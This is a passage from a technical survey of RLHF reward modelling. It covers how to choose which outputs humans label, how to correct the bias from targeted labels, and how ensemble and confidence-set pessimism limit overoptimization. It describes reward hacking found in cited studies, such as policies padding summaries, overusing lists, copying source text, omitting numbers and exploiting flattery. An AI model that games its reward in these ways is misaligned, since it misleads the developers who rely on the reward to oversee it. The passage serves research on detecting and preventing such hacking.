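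Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, measured how well calibrated a reward was on the outputs of the policy trained on it. The reward was a 26-billion-parameter model's probability that the answer to a mathematics problem is correct. They rescaled this probability with two parameters fitted on 1,024 labelled answers from other models, then trained a small policy on the result. Over 25,600 answers, the calibration error was 0.074, and the average reward stayed slightly below the true accuracy throughout. In a second run, on problems the policy mostly failed, the average reward was 0.28 and the true accuracy was 0.17.

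A change in the proportion of correct answers can produce this error without any reward hacking. In the calibration data, 36% of answers were correct. An answer with a 50% probability of being correct there would have a probability of only about 27%, given the same evidence, in a set where 17% are correct. The same explanation fits the first run, where the policy was right more often than the models in the calibration data and the rewards came out slightly low.

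Refitting a calibration on about a hundred new labels can partly correct it for a new domain. When Agnihotri and Kapoor applied a calibration fitted on mathematics to computer code, the error was 0.142. Refitting its two parameters on 100 labelled code answers reduced the error to 0.090. During training, the refit needs labels on the current policy's outputs. Even then, two parameters can correct only the general level of confidence. To find which outputs the human labels don't cover, a developer still needs a measure such as u, computed from the human labels alone.

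## Choosing which outputs humans should label

An uncertainty estimate computed from human labels shows which kinds of output those labels don't cover, so a natural next step is to ask people to label such outputs. Researchers have used disagreement between reward models to choose queries since 2017. Their results give stronger support for collecting labels on the policy's current outputs throughout training than for choosing among those outputs by uncertainty. Targeted queries also produce an unrepresentative set of labels, which can badly distort a developer's estimate of how often the judge is wrong.

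### Disagreement between three reward models

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots without access to the score. People watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better one. A reward model learned from their choices while the agent trained on its predictions. To decide which clips people should see, the researchers used a simple rule:

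1. Train three reward models, each on a different random resample of the human comparisons.
2. Draw ten times as many pairs of clips as people will judge.
3. Have each reward model predict which clip a person would choose.
4. Send people the pairs on which the three predictions vary most.

They tested this on eight robot tasks and seven Atari games. With 700 human comparisons per task, the robots performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. With 5,500 comparisons, the agents learned most of the Atari games to some degree, though in Qbert they never got past the first level. Each comparison took a person three to five seconds, so a task needed between half an hour and five hours of human time. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour.

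According to the abstract, people judged less than 1% of the agent's experience, though one version says about 0.1%. The body of the paper doesn't settle which is right, since it also mentions a reduction of "roughly 3 orders of magnitude". The Atari runs fit the higher figure better. Each agent played for 50 million time steps, and people saw at most 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips, which is 275,000 steps, or 0.55%. The human share is much smaller if we count labels instead of footage. The reward model scored every step, so there were at most 5,500 labels for 50 million scores, or about 0.01%.

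Christiano and colleagues also tested randomly chosen pairs. The disagreement rule did worse than random choice in some tasks, and they call it a crude approximation to the value of a query. Labeling only clips from the beginning of training had a clearer effect. The reward model captured only part of the goal, because the agent moved on to situations nobody had judged. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played extremely long rallies.

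### Ten times fewer labels, with a simulated human

The largest reported saving comes from Google DeepMind. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on up to 200,000 prompts, with one comparison per prompt. The labels came from a reward model rather than from people. This reward model was built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Google had trained it on real human choices. It scored the two responses to each prompt, and a random draw with the Bradley–Terry probability decided the winner.

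They compared four ways of collecting the labels:

- *Offline.* The starting policy writes all the pairs. The developer fits the reward model once and then trains the policy on it.
- *Periodic.* After every 25,600 choices, the latest policy writes the next set of pairs, and the developer retrains both models from their starting points on all the choices so far.
- *Online.* Both models change a little after every 64 choices. The current policy writes 16 responses to each prompt, and the simulated human compares two of them picked at random.
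- *Online with targeted queries.* This works in the same way, except that the reward model's uncertainty determines which two responses to compare.

For the targeted version, Asghari and colleagues added 100 small heads to the reward model. Each head is the sum of two networks, one with fixed random weights and one that learns from the choices. The fixed networks keep the heads' predictions different where there are no labels. The heads add less than 5% to the number of parameters, and training them does not change the main network.

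Sixteen responses make 120 possible pairs. Each head predicts the probability that one response beats the other, and humans label the pair whose probability varies most across heads. This may not be the pair whose score margin varies most. If three heads score response A above response B by 3, 5 and 7 points, all of them give A at least a 95% chance of winning, and the standard deviation of that probability is only 2 percentage points. For a second pair with margins of −1, 0 and 1 points, the margins vary half as much, but the probabilities are 27%, 50% and 73%, with a standard deviation of 19 points. A label is far more useful for the second pair, because it helps to decide which response is better.

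In an example from Asghari and colleagues, the prompt asks whether a comment is positive or negative. The pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral."

The policy then trains on the reward model's predictions. If p is the predicted probability that a response beats the other one in its pair, the update pushes the log probability of that response up or down in proportion to

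p − ½ + ε

Asghari and colleagues call the small positive number ε an affirmative nudge. Without it, a response with a 70% chance of winning gets a push of +0.2 and its rival gets −0.2. If ε is 0.05, for example, they get +0.25 and −0.15. Earlier online methods improved for a while and then collapsed, and the nudge prevented this without a lower learning rate. Asghari and colleagues don't explain why it works. One possible reason is that pushing a response down frees probability, some of which may go to outputs that nobody has judged. With the nudge, the pushes on a pair add up to more than zero, which helps keep probability on responses the policy already writes.

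With targeted queries, the policy needed fewer than 20,000 choices to reach the win rate that offline training reached with 200,000. The 1,000-fold gain in the abstract is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted the curve

win rate = 1 − ½ · (n/a)^(−b)

to each method, where n is the number of choices and a and b are constants. They then projected that a million choices with targeted queries would match a billion offline ones. Between the measured result and the projection, the number of targeted choices grows 50-fold and the number of offline choices 5,000-fold. For that to happen, b has to be about 2.2 times as large for the targeted method, and the offline curve has to keep its shape far beyond the data.

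The simulated human also makes the task easier than it would be with people, because its choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly and real choices don't. It supplied both the training labels and the final win rates, so the results cannot show whether the policy learned to exploit the simulated human's errors.

### How much comes from uncertainty

The tenfold saving over offline training cannot all be credited to choosing pairs by uncertainty, because the winning method also collects labels on the current policy's outputs. Asghari and colleagues credit both changes with large gains and plot the win rate of the online method without targeting, but they quantify the saving only for the full method. The 2017 experiments also suggest that the timing of labels matters apart from targeting, since labels from the start of training alone did badly and random queries sometimes did better than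 targeted ones.

Adaptive collection also falls outside the logarithmic label law of Aouad and colleagues, which assumes that the developer chooses the pairs without any knowledge of the rewards. In online training, earlier labels have already shaped the policy that generates the next pair. Aouad and colleagues leave this case to future work.

Adaptive choice alone would not exceed the ceiling in their model, though, because each new response is still drawn at random, whatever the earlier labels were. Exceeding it requires a reward model that generalizes, so that a label on one response improves the policy's next responses and people then compare better ones. Real reward models generalize to some extent, so a KL budget based only on the label count may be too strict for online training. Asghari and colleagues report win rates and not KL divergence, so their results don't show by how much.

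### Where random choice did as well

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, found no benefit from targeting. In their experiment, the small open model Qwen3-8B wrote short stories and also graded them, and Claude Opus 4.1 played the human expert. The grader learned from the expert only through its prompt, which contained a grading rubric or a few example critiques. From a pool of about 100 stories, Ye and Benton chose the ones for the prompt in three ways:

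- at random
- by variance, which meant grading each story ten times with the small model and choosing those with the highest standard deviation relative to their mean grade
- by disagreement, which here meant the gap between the small model's assessment and the expert's

They then measured how well the small model's grades correlated with the expert's. Neither rule beat random choice, at the start or after the policy had trained against the grader. The correlation differed more between two prompts based on the same stories than its average did between selection rules.

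The disagreement rule cannot save labels, because it needs the expert's grade for every story in the pool. But it shows what would happen if a developer knew exactly where the grader was wrong, and even that knowledge didn't help. A better uncertainty estimate would therefore probably not have made targeting work in this experiment.

In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Lee and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion with online DPO. They trained four policies with up to 7 billion parameters, using several reward models and GPT-5 models as judges. Their targeted method didn't consistently improve win rate over random choice, and each cycle of querying and updating took about 20 times as long. Targeting did help some fragile runs. When they trained Gemma 2B, random choice lowered accuracy on standard benchmarks by an average of 10 points with one judge and 12 with another, with enormous variation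 between runs, while targeting kept accuracy almost unchanged.

However, their targeting rule is quite different from DeepMind's. It selects the prompts where the policy is least certain what to write, and then the response pairs with the largest difference in the policy's implied reward. A large difference means the policy already ranks the two clearly. The experiment therefore shows little about choosing pairs on which several reward models disagree.

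### What could explain the difference

The most likely explanation for Ye and Benton's result is that their reward model could take in only a little feedback. Their prompts had room for 5 to 10 full examples, and rewording a prompt changed the correlation by about 0.1 in either direction, which could easily hide an advantage from better examples. Asghari and colleagues instead updated the reward model's weights on thousands of choices, so a small advantage per choice could accumulate.

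DeepMind's uncertainty estimate comes from heads that disagree where human labels are missing, whereas ten grades from the same model vary mostly because of random sampling. Dividing the standard deviation by the mean also favours stories with low grades. A story with a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 4 ranks above one with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 10, even though the second story's grades vary more.

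Part of DeepMind's gain may come from avoiding near-duplicates. When a prompt calls for a short answer, two random responses often mean the same thing, and the choice between them is close to random. The uncertainty rule skips such pairs, but so would a rule that compares the wording or meaning of the responses, which would take much less compute. Asghari and colleagues don't report testing such a rule. Avoiding near-duplicates would have helped less in Ye and Benton's experiment, because any two 1,000-word stories differ and every story came with a written critique.

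Finally, a query can reduce uncertainty without improving the policy. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, prove that this can happen with an existing method that favours responses whose advantage over a reference is uncertain. In their example, the best of three possible responses has a reward of 1 and the other two have a reward of 0. Suppose the best response is the reference and does not come up early on. The policy then concentrates on the other two, because their advantage over the reference is unknown, and draws both sides of each comparison from them. People repeatedly compare the two bad responses with each other, which never reveals that the reference is better.

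Li and Yan show that the policy has at least a 16% chance of staying at least half a point short of the best one for a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the reward range divided by β. If the range is ten times β, that number is about 11,000. Comparing each new response with one from the starting policy doesn't always solve the problem, because a poor starting policy loses nearly every comparison and the labels then carry little information. Li and Yan's method instead compares a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy.

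Uncertain outputs are worth labeling when the label could change what the policy tends to write. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) makes a related point by bounding the number of labels by how hard it is to rule out a reward that would reverse a preference. DeepMind's rule partly meets this condition because it considers only responses from the current policy and selects pairs whose winner is uncertain.

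### Sending each item to a person or an AI judge

A developer who has an AI judge can let it label the easy items and have people label the rest. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Who Should We Listen to More?* with preferences that differ from person to person. A 4-billion-parameter model predicted which of two responses a given person would prefer, and they replaced a fifth of its predictions with that person's own choice.

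To pick that fifth, they estimated how wrong each prediction was likely to be. Let p be the small model's probability that the person prefers response A, and let μ be the average probability from three stronger models. If μ is right, the expected squared error of the small model's label is

μ(1 − p)² + (1 − μ)p²

Suppose the small model gives A a 90% chance and the stronger models give it 30%. The expected squared error is 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.7 × 0.81 = 0.57. For a second item where all the models give A a 50% chance, it is 0.25. A rule that selects uncertain predictions would choose the second item, but the first label is more likely to be badly wrong, and you can't tell this from the small model's confidence alone.

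Ding and colleagues measured the quality of the resulting dataset as one minus its average squared error. On the first of their four main datasets, quality was 81.9% with no human labels. Labelling a random fifth raised it to 85.5%, choosing that fifth by disagreement among the three stronger models raised it to 87.4%, and choosing it by the judge's expected error raised it to 90.4%. The other datasets gave similar results.

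They also trained policies on the labels, using a version of the rule that gives extra weight to a chosen group and to people whose preferences the small model predicts badly. This version closed 75–86% of the gap between training on the small model's labels alone and training on the true labels, compared with 40–49% for the rule based on uncertain predictions. In a small test, 13 people ranked the responses of four policies. The policy trained with a fifth of the true labels had an average rank of 2.30 and the policy trained with all of them had 2.31, though the fully labelled policy came first more often (38% against 27%).

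These figures probably overstate the value of the human labels. The "people" in the training data were synthetic profiles with synthetic preferences. The stronger models were used only to choose the queries, while the weak model supplied all the AI labels. A developer with access to the stronger models could use them as judges instead, which might close part of the gap without any human labels.

The same kind of routing works between a small reward model and an AI judge that takes more compute to run. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 6,800 human comparisons and sent the pairs on which it was uncertain to DeepSeek-R1. On RM-Bench, a test with deliberately misleading styles, the small model alone was 68.0% accurate. Sending 44% of the pairs to the judge raised accuracy to 81.9% when the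 pairs were chosen by uncertainty and to 77.1% when they were chosen at random.

The advantage was smaller in policy training. When about 18% of pairs went to the judge, the policy won 29.8% of comparisons on a chat benchmark with uncertainty-based routing and 28.5% with random routing. With no judge, it won 28.1%. Xu and colleagues route only on epistemic uncertainty, because a better judge cannot settle a question on which people disagree. They suggest sending the most uncertain pairs to people but didn't test this.

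All these triggers can fail when every model involved shares a mistaken preference, because the models agree confidently and the item never reaches a person. *CropReward* (2026), a dataset of preferences between cropped photographs, limits this risk by having people supply every final label. Five AI judges vote on each of about 107,000 pairs, and the votes determine only how many people see it. Two people judge a pair if the vote is unanimous, four if three or four judges agree, and six if the vote is closer. People never see the votes and can overrule a unanimous panel, but this design costs far more than routing.

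### Why targeted labels distort averages

Suppose a policy has generated 10,000 outputs and an AI judge has labelled all of them. An uncertainty estimate flags 1,000. The developer requests a human label for each flagged output with 50% probability and for each of the others with 1% probability. The judge is wrong on 30% of the flagged outputs and 2% of the rest.

| | Outputs | Judge errors | Expected queries | Errors among queries |
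|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 300 | 500 | 150 |
| Not flagged | 9,000 | 180 | 90 | 1.8 |
| Total | 10,000 | 480 | 590 | 151.8 |

The judge's true error rate is 480 / 10,000 = 4.8%, but its error rate among the queried outputs is 151.8 / 590, or about 26%. A developer who treated the labelled sample as representative would estimate an error rate more than five times the true one.

*Inverse-probability weighting* corrects this by counting each label as 1/π labels, where π was the probability of the query. A flagged output counts as 2 and any other output as 100. The estimated number of errors is then

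150 × 2 + 1.8 × 100 = 300 + 180 = 480

which gives the true rate of 4.8%. The correction works because an output counts as 1/π with probability π and as zero otherwise, so on average it counts exactly once. The debiasing formula from prediction-powered inference extends in the same way. *Empirical Bayes Rebiasing* (2026) attributes this version to Zrnic and Candès in 2024. For N outputs with judge scores a and human scores h, the estimate is

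(average of a over all N outputs) + (1/N) · (sum of (h − a)/π over the queried outputs)

The developer has to record π when making the query, because it depends on the reward model's state at that moment and may be impossible to reconstruct later. Every output also needs some chance of being selected. If people had labelled only flagged outputs, no weighting could have recovered the 180 errors among the others. DeepMind's rule has this limitation because it always picks the most uncertain of 120 pairs. It works for finding informative comparisons, but the resulting labels can't be used to estimate how often the reward model is right on ordinary pairs.

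Targeted labeling can be less of a problem for training a reward model than for estimating an average. If the choice of query depends only on the outputs, people's preferences between those outputs are the same as in a random sample, and a sufficiently flexible model can learn them without reweighting the labels. A model that cannot fit all the data will fit the heavily queried kinds of output at the expense of the others. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* describes the same problem in leaderboards, where unequal sampling can produce the wrong ranking of chatbots even with unlimited data. Estimating error rates, win rates or calibration on the policy's ordinary outputs always requires either reweighting or a separate random sample.

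If a developer keeps requesting labels until the confidence interval looks good enough, an ordinary interval no longer has its stated reliability, as *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) points out. To avoid this, the developer can fix the number of labels in advance or use an interval designed to remain valid at any stopping point.

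### Splitting the budget

Weighting removes the bias, but it can make an estimate very noisy. In the example, almost all the uncertainty comes from the 90 labels that count as 100 each. One more error among them raises the estimated error rate by one percentage point. The weighted estimate has a standard error of 1.3 points, whereas 590 purely random labels would give 0.9. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) found the same effect when a language model's stated confidence determined which texts people labelled. Very confident answers got tiny sampling probabilities, and the confidence intervals often became wide. A more cautious method was "essentially never worse" than uniform or confidence-based sampling.

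The developer could divide the same 590 labels in other ways:

| Division of 590 labels | Labels on flagged outputs | Judge errors found | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All random | 59 | 28 | 0.9 points |
| Most precise estimate | 160 | 57 | 0.7 points |
| Half random, half flagged | 325 | 103 | 0.8 points |
| 50% of flagged, 1% of the rest | 500 | 152 | 1.3 points |

The estimate is most precise when the query rate is proportional to the standard deviation of the judge's errors. This standard deviation is √(0.3 × 0.7) = 0.46 for flagged outputs and √(0.02 × 0.98) = 0.14 for the others, so flagged outputs should get about 3.3 times the query rate of the others, not 50 times. But training benefits from finding the judge's errors, because those labels change a debiased loss. An even split finds nearly four times as many errors as random sampling and still measures the error rate slightly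 better.

An even split is therefore a reasonable default. The developer draws half the labels uniformly from the current policy's outputs and the other half at random from the flagged ones, and records each output's total probability of being selected. Every output then has at least half the chance of being labeled that it would have under purely random sampling. Even if the flags are worthless, the weighted estimate is at least as precise as one from the random half alone. The rule follows from this arithmetic, but none of the training experiments described here tested it.

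Three adjustments make the rule safer:

- *Start with random labels.* Before people have labelled anything, the developer doesn't know where the judge goes wrong. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) begins with a uniformly random phase, uses it to train a model that predicts the judge's errors, and only then directs human labels to where the predicted error is high.
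- *Keep at least 300 random labels in each round.* If a failure affects 1% of outputs, 300 random labels will include at least one case with a probability of 95%. A failure that affects 0.1% takes about 3,000. This matters most for errors that all the models share, since no disagreement will flag them. With a budget of 400, the developer should therefore target only 100.
- *Check that targeting helps.* The developer can train one reward model on random labels and another on the same number of mixed labels, then compare them on random labels held back from both. If the mixed set doesn't give better predictions, all the labels should be random, as Ye and Benton's results would suggest.

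If targeting does help, the random share can shrink but not disappear. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* proves that if the chance of querying some comparison falls towards zero, no well-behaved estimate of its outcome can improve at the usual rate, where quadrupling the number of rounds halves the error. The only exception is a judge that predicts every human answer perfectly, which is impossible when people disagree.

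## Penalizing uncertain rewards during training

Even when queries are chosen well, many outputs receive scores based on almost no human evidence. Pessimism lowers the reward for these outputs, so the policy gains less by moving towards them. It has a guarantee that ordinary training lacks, and experiments show that it reduces overoptimization, but it does not protect against errors that all the reward models share.

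### Three versions of pessimism

Suppose five reward models score two outputs.

| Output | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.00 |
| B | 4.0, 3.5, 0.5, 2.0, 3.0 | 2.6 | 0.5 | 1.06 |

B has the higher mean score. The *ensemble minimum* uses the lowest of the five scores as the reward, so A gets the higher reward because one model gave B only 0.5. The *variance penalty* subtracts λ times the variance of the scores from their mean. The variances are 0.004 for A and 1.54 for B, so with λ = 1, A gets the higher reward under this rule too.

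The effect of the variance penalty depends on the scale of the rewards. With λ = 0.25, B still wins 2.2 to 2.0. If every score doubles, the variances quadruple and A wins 4.0 to 3.7. A developer therefore can't copy λ from another project without checking the reward scale. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation avoids this problem. The minimum has no weight to tune, but its penalty grows with the size of the ensemble. With normally distributed scores, the lowest of five is on average 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of twenty is 1.9 below.

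A third version applies pessimism to the whole policy instead of to each output. The developer defines a *confidence set*, which contains every reward function that fits the labels reasonably well. Training then maximizes the policy's average reward under whichever function in the set makes that average lowest. Suppose the set has two functions, and the policy writes outputs C and D equally often. One function gives C 4 points and D none, and the other does the reverse. If each output gets its lowest score, C and D both get 0, so the policy scores 0. The whole-policy version gives it 2, because its average is 2 under either function. For the same set of functions, the lowest average is never below the average of the lowest scores, so this version is never more pessimistic than the per-output one.

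For a reward model whose last layer is a weighted sum, the lowest average has a simple formula. Let θ̂ be the fitted weights and Σ the matrix built from the labelled comparisons. The confidence set contains all weights θ with

(θ − θ̂)ᵀ Σ (θ − θ̂) ≤ b²

Let z be the average features of the policy's outputs minus those of some reference outputs. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the lowest value of θᵀz over this set is

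θ̂ᵀz − b·√(zᵀΣ⁻¹z)

The square root is the last-layer uncertainty u, so the policy's reward is its estimated advantage over the reference minus b times the uncertainty in that advantage. Without a reference, the penalty would also include uncertainty that comparisons cannot resolve, because it concerns features that all the outputs share.

### When the best-fitting reward fails

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) gives a small example in which the best-fitting reward fails and pessimism succeeds. The four possible outputs differ in two features, which we can call flattery, worth −1, and a worked example, worth 0.1. The best output has the worked example and no flattery.

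People compare flattery plus an example with flattery alone 999 times, and flattery alone with a plain answer only once. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the flattering answer has a 27% chance of winning this one comparison. If it wins, the best fit makes the value of flattery as large as allowed, about 1.36 under the limit that Zhu and colleagues put on the weights. The other 999 labels cannot correct the mistake, and neither could thousands more like them, because both outputs in each of those pairs contain flattery.

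The table shows the rewards after this unlucky label. The plain answer is the reference, and the estimated value of the worked example is correct.

| Output | True reward | Best fit | u | b = 1 | b = 2.5 | b = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Example | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.02 | −0.03 |
| Flattery | −1.00 | 1.36 | 0.71 | 0.65 | −0.41 | −1.47 |
| Both | −0.90 | 1.46 | 0.71 | 0.75 | −0.31 | −1.37 |

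With the best-fit reward, the policy chooses flattery with a worked example, which is one point worse than the best output. It makes the same choice with a weak penalty (b = 1). With b = 2.5, it chooses the worked example without flattery, although nobody compared that output with any other. With b = 4, the penalty outweighs the small gain from the example, so the policy chooses the plain answer.

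### What the theorem guarantees

Zhu and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum of known features and b is large enough that the confidence set contains the true weights with probability 1 − δ. Then, with the same probability, the pessimistic policy falls short of any other policy by at most 2b·u, where u is the uncertainty about that other policy.

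The proof takes one line. Measure every reward relative to the reference and call the penalized reward the low estimate. If the true weights are in the set, the low estimate for any policy is at most its true reward, and at least its true reward minus 2b·u. Therefore

true reward of the pessimistic policy ≥ its low estimate ≥ low estimate of the other policy ≥ true reward of the other policy − 2b·u

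The middle step holds because the pessimistic policy has the highest low estimate of all.

The bound includes only the uncertainty about the comparison policy. For a policy trained on the best-fitting reward, the same argument gives a bound with an extra term for the uncertainty about the trained policy. That term can be very large because the outputs that the reward model overrates often have uncertain rewards.

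The labels cover a policy well if they provide evidence about the features that distinguish it from the reference, which makes u small. The pessimistic policy is almost as good as the best policy that the labels cover well, but it may be far worse than the best policy overall.

In a useful special case, the starting policy is both the reference and the policy for comparison. Its u is then zero, so the trained policy is at least as good as the starting policy with probability 1 − δ. This guarantee holds however few labels there are, which makes it the most relevant one for a developer with a small human-labelled set.

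With d features and n comparisons, the pessimistic method's shortfall at a given level of coverage is proportional to √(d/n). Zhu and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

The theorem is much less useful for choosing b. It requires b to be a constant times √(d + log(1/δ))/γ, where γ is at most a quarter. With 4,096 features, that is at least 256 times the constant. If the constant is 1, a feature worth 0.1 points would need about 6.5 million comparisons before the policy could use it. Developers therefore tune b by experiment and lose the formal guarantee. When training also changes the features, the error bound of Zhu and colleagues has a term that does not vanish with more labels.

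### Outputs unlike anything labelled

In the flattery example, nobody had compared the output itself, but the labels still covered it because other comparisons had tested its only feature. When no label bears on a feature, no method can guarantee an improvement from using that feature.

Suppose none of the labelled outputs contains a table, and two reward functions differ only in how they score tables. One adds 3 points to an output with a table, and the other subtracts 3. Every human label is equally likely under both functions, so a training method that uses only the labels will produce the same policy whichever function is true. If that policy raises the share of outputs with tables by 20 percentage points, its average reward rises by 0.6 points under the first function and falls by 0.6 under the second. A method guaranteed to do no harm must leave the use of tables unchanged, so it can't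 gain from them either.

Adjusting the penalty can't show which function is right. Only more information can. It might come from an AI judge that has read what people think of tables, or from an assumption that people like tables for the same reasons as lists. The surest source is a human label. With a difference of 3 points, a single comparison between a table and the same content in prose would point to the right function 95% of the time.

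### Ensembles under simulated and human preferences

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) tested the minimum and the variance penalty in a setup like that of Gao and colleagues. A 7-billion-parameter reward model provided the gold reward and labelled pairs of answers to 46,000 instructions. Five 44-million-parameter proxy models learned from the same labels and differed only in their random seeds. In some runs, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between people.

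In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 draws, neither pessimistic rule led to overoptimization, but the plain mean did when the labels were noisy. The abstract reports improvements of up to 70% over a single reward model, while the body gives about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. These figures compare gold rewards at the largest n, where the single models had already passed their peak. A developer who stopped at a single model's peak would gain less from switching to an ensemble. The mean also improved on single models, so part of the gain probably came from averaging rather than pessimism.

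Overoptimization was harder to control in reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, both pessimistic rules reduced it but did not end it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented it without noticeably reducing performance, whereas a single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably reduced the final reward. With noisy labels, the variance penalty kept the policy in the region where the reward models agreed. Disagreement within the ensemble rose by only 20% during training, compared with about 2.5-fold when training on the mean reward.

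Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reached a less favourable conclusion in *Helping or Herding?*. They used human preference data for Reddit summaries and helpful dialogue, and a reward for factual accuracy on news summaries. They pretrained T5, the underlying language model, five times from scratch at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each copy five times per task, giving 25 reward models for each task and size. The models were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons, but two models with different pretraining disagreed on the best of 16 answers more than half the time.

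A larger reward model then judged the results. On Reddit summaries, best-of-n sampling with a single reward model beat the starting policy 85.3% of the time. An ensemble of five models that shared pretraining beat it 87.3% of the time, and an ensemble of five separately pretrained models beat it 90% of the time. In reinforcement learning, overoptimization was most common with single models and rarest with ensembles of separately pretrained models. How the scores were combined made little difference. The mean was usually the best method or close to it, and the minimum was generally worse.

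Eisenstein and colleagues also looked at what the policies wrote, and found five kinds of reward hacking that the ensembles did not prevent:

- In dialogue, the share of answers formatted as lists rose to about 50%, from about 8% in the preference data.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length.
- Reddit summaries also copied passages about twice as long from the original post.
- News summaries became much shorter.
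- News summaries left out numbers, which made them less specific and harder to get wrong.

### Why the verdicts differ

An ensemble can only correct errors that differ between its members. Suppose five reward models share an error that overrates long answers by 1.5 points, and each also has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.2. Their mean overrates long answers by 1.5 points, and their minimum by about 1.3. The expected variance is only about 0.03, so a variance penalty with λ = 1 hardly changes the reward. If instead the shared error is zero and the independent errors have a standard deviation of 1.5, averaging the five models cuts the standard deviation of the error to 0.67, and disagreement between them shows where the error is likely to be large.

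*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) proves that a policy trained on the ensemble approaches one trained on the gold reward as the ensemble grows, provided the members' errors are unbiased, but that reward hacking persists at any ensemble size if the members share an error. It also shows that the loss from a wrong reward grows exponentially with the size of the error and with the inverse of the KL penalty's weight, so even a modest shared error can cause a large loss when the penalty is weak.

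Most of the errors that Coste and colleagues introduced were correctable. Flipped labels favour no particular style, so what each model learns from them probably depends a good deal on its random seed. But human labels have consistent patterns, such as a slight preference for longer summaries and more copied text, and every model learns these. Models that share pretraining can also share errors from it, which would explain why ensembles of separately pretrained models did better.

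The two studies also measured different things. Coste and colleagues counted a run as overoptimized if the gold model's score fell. If the gold model gave longer answers higher scores, a policy that padded its answers would have appeared to improve. Eisenstein and colleagues could see padding directly in the outputs. Where the studies measured the same thing, they mostly agree that ensembles help and that reinforcement learning still overoptimizes in some settings.

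Strict pessimism has been tested less against real reward hacking than these results might suggest. Eisenstein and colleagues tracked the five hacks using the mean of the ensemble rather than the minimum. The minimum might have resisted lists, which became dominant under only three of the five members, but it would have had little chance of resisting long summaries, since every member rewarded those.

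### Training against the worst reward function

Zhang and colleagues, whose last-layer uncertainty estimate needs only one reward model, also built a training method on whole-policy pessimism. At each update, the method does the following:

1. Average the features of the policy's current outputs and subtract the average features of a set of reference responses.
2. Find the weights in the confidence set that make this difference look worst.
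3. Score the outputs with those weights.
4. Update the policy, with the usual KL penalty.

The worst weights change as the policy changes. If the policy has been drifting towards long answers and the labels provide little information about length, step 2 lowers the weight on length. Long answers then lose reward, while short answers that bring the average length back down can gain some. An output that is unusual in a way unrelated to length receives little penalty, whereas a per-output rule would penalize it in full.

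Zhang and colleagues first compared the adversarial method with ordinary reinforcement learning, using the same gold model as in their uncertainty tests. The gold reward fell late in ordinary training but stayed high with the adversarial method. They then trained reward models on human preferences and compared the resulting policies, using a combination of GPT-4 and human judgments. The table gives the percentages of comparisons the adversarial method won and lost, leaving out ties.

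| Opponent | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 31 to 20 | 75 to 18 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning with reference responses | 35.5 to 25 | 55 to 39 |
| Same uncertainty estimate, penalty on each output | 36 to 24.5 | 67 to 30 |
| Ensemble of three 7-billion-parameter models | 29 to 22 | 60 to 33 |
| Adversarial method without reference responses | 36.5 to 30.5 | 74 to 17 |

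Much of the adversarial method's advantage on summaries came from its reference responses. When ordinary training used them too, the lead shrank from 57 points to 16. The 16-point lead is the best measure of what pessimism added, but it may be partly chance. The percentages for summaries are all whole numbers, which suggests only about 100 comparisons per row. The comparison with a per-output penalty doesn't show that whole-policy pessimism works better, because only the adversarial method had reference responses, although the theory gives a good reason to expect it.

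The references are also human input. A developer with a few hundred good human-written answers can use them here even if they come with no comparisons.

### Making uncertain outputs harder to move

Another approach leaves the reward alone and makes the KL penalty depend on uncertainty. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, multiply each output's penalty by the variance of its reward:

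R(x, y) = r(x, y) − σ²(x, y) · log [π(y|x)/ρ(y|x)]

Take outputs A and B from the five-model example, and let the starting policy write each half the time. With an ordinary KL penalty of weight 1, the best policy writes B 65% of the time because of its higher mean. With the variance-weighted penalty, it writes B only 27% of the time. B becomes rarer than it was at the start because the logarithm is negative for an output that has lost probability, which turns the penalty into a bonus that grows with the variance. (The closed-form solution that Banerjee and colleagues give omits a constant that matters when variances differ, so a developer should optimize the formula above directly.)

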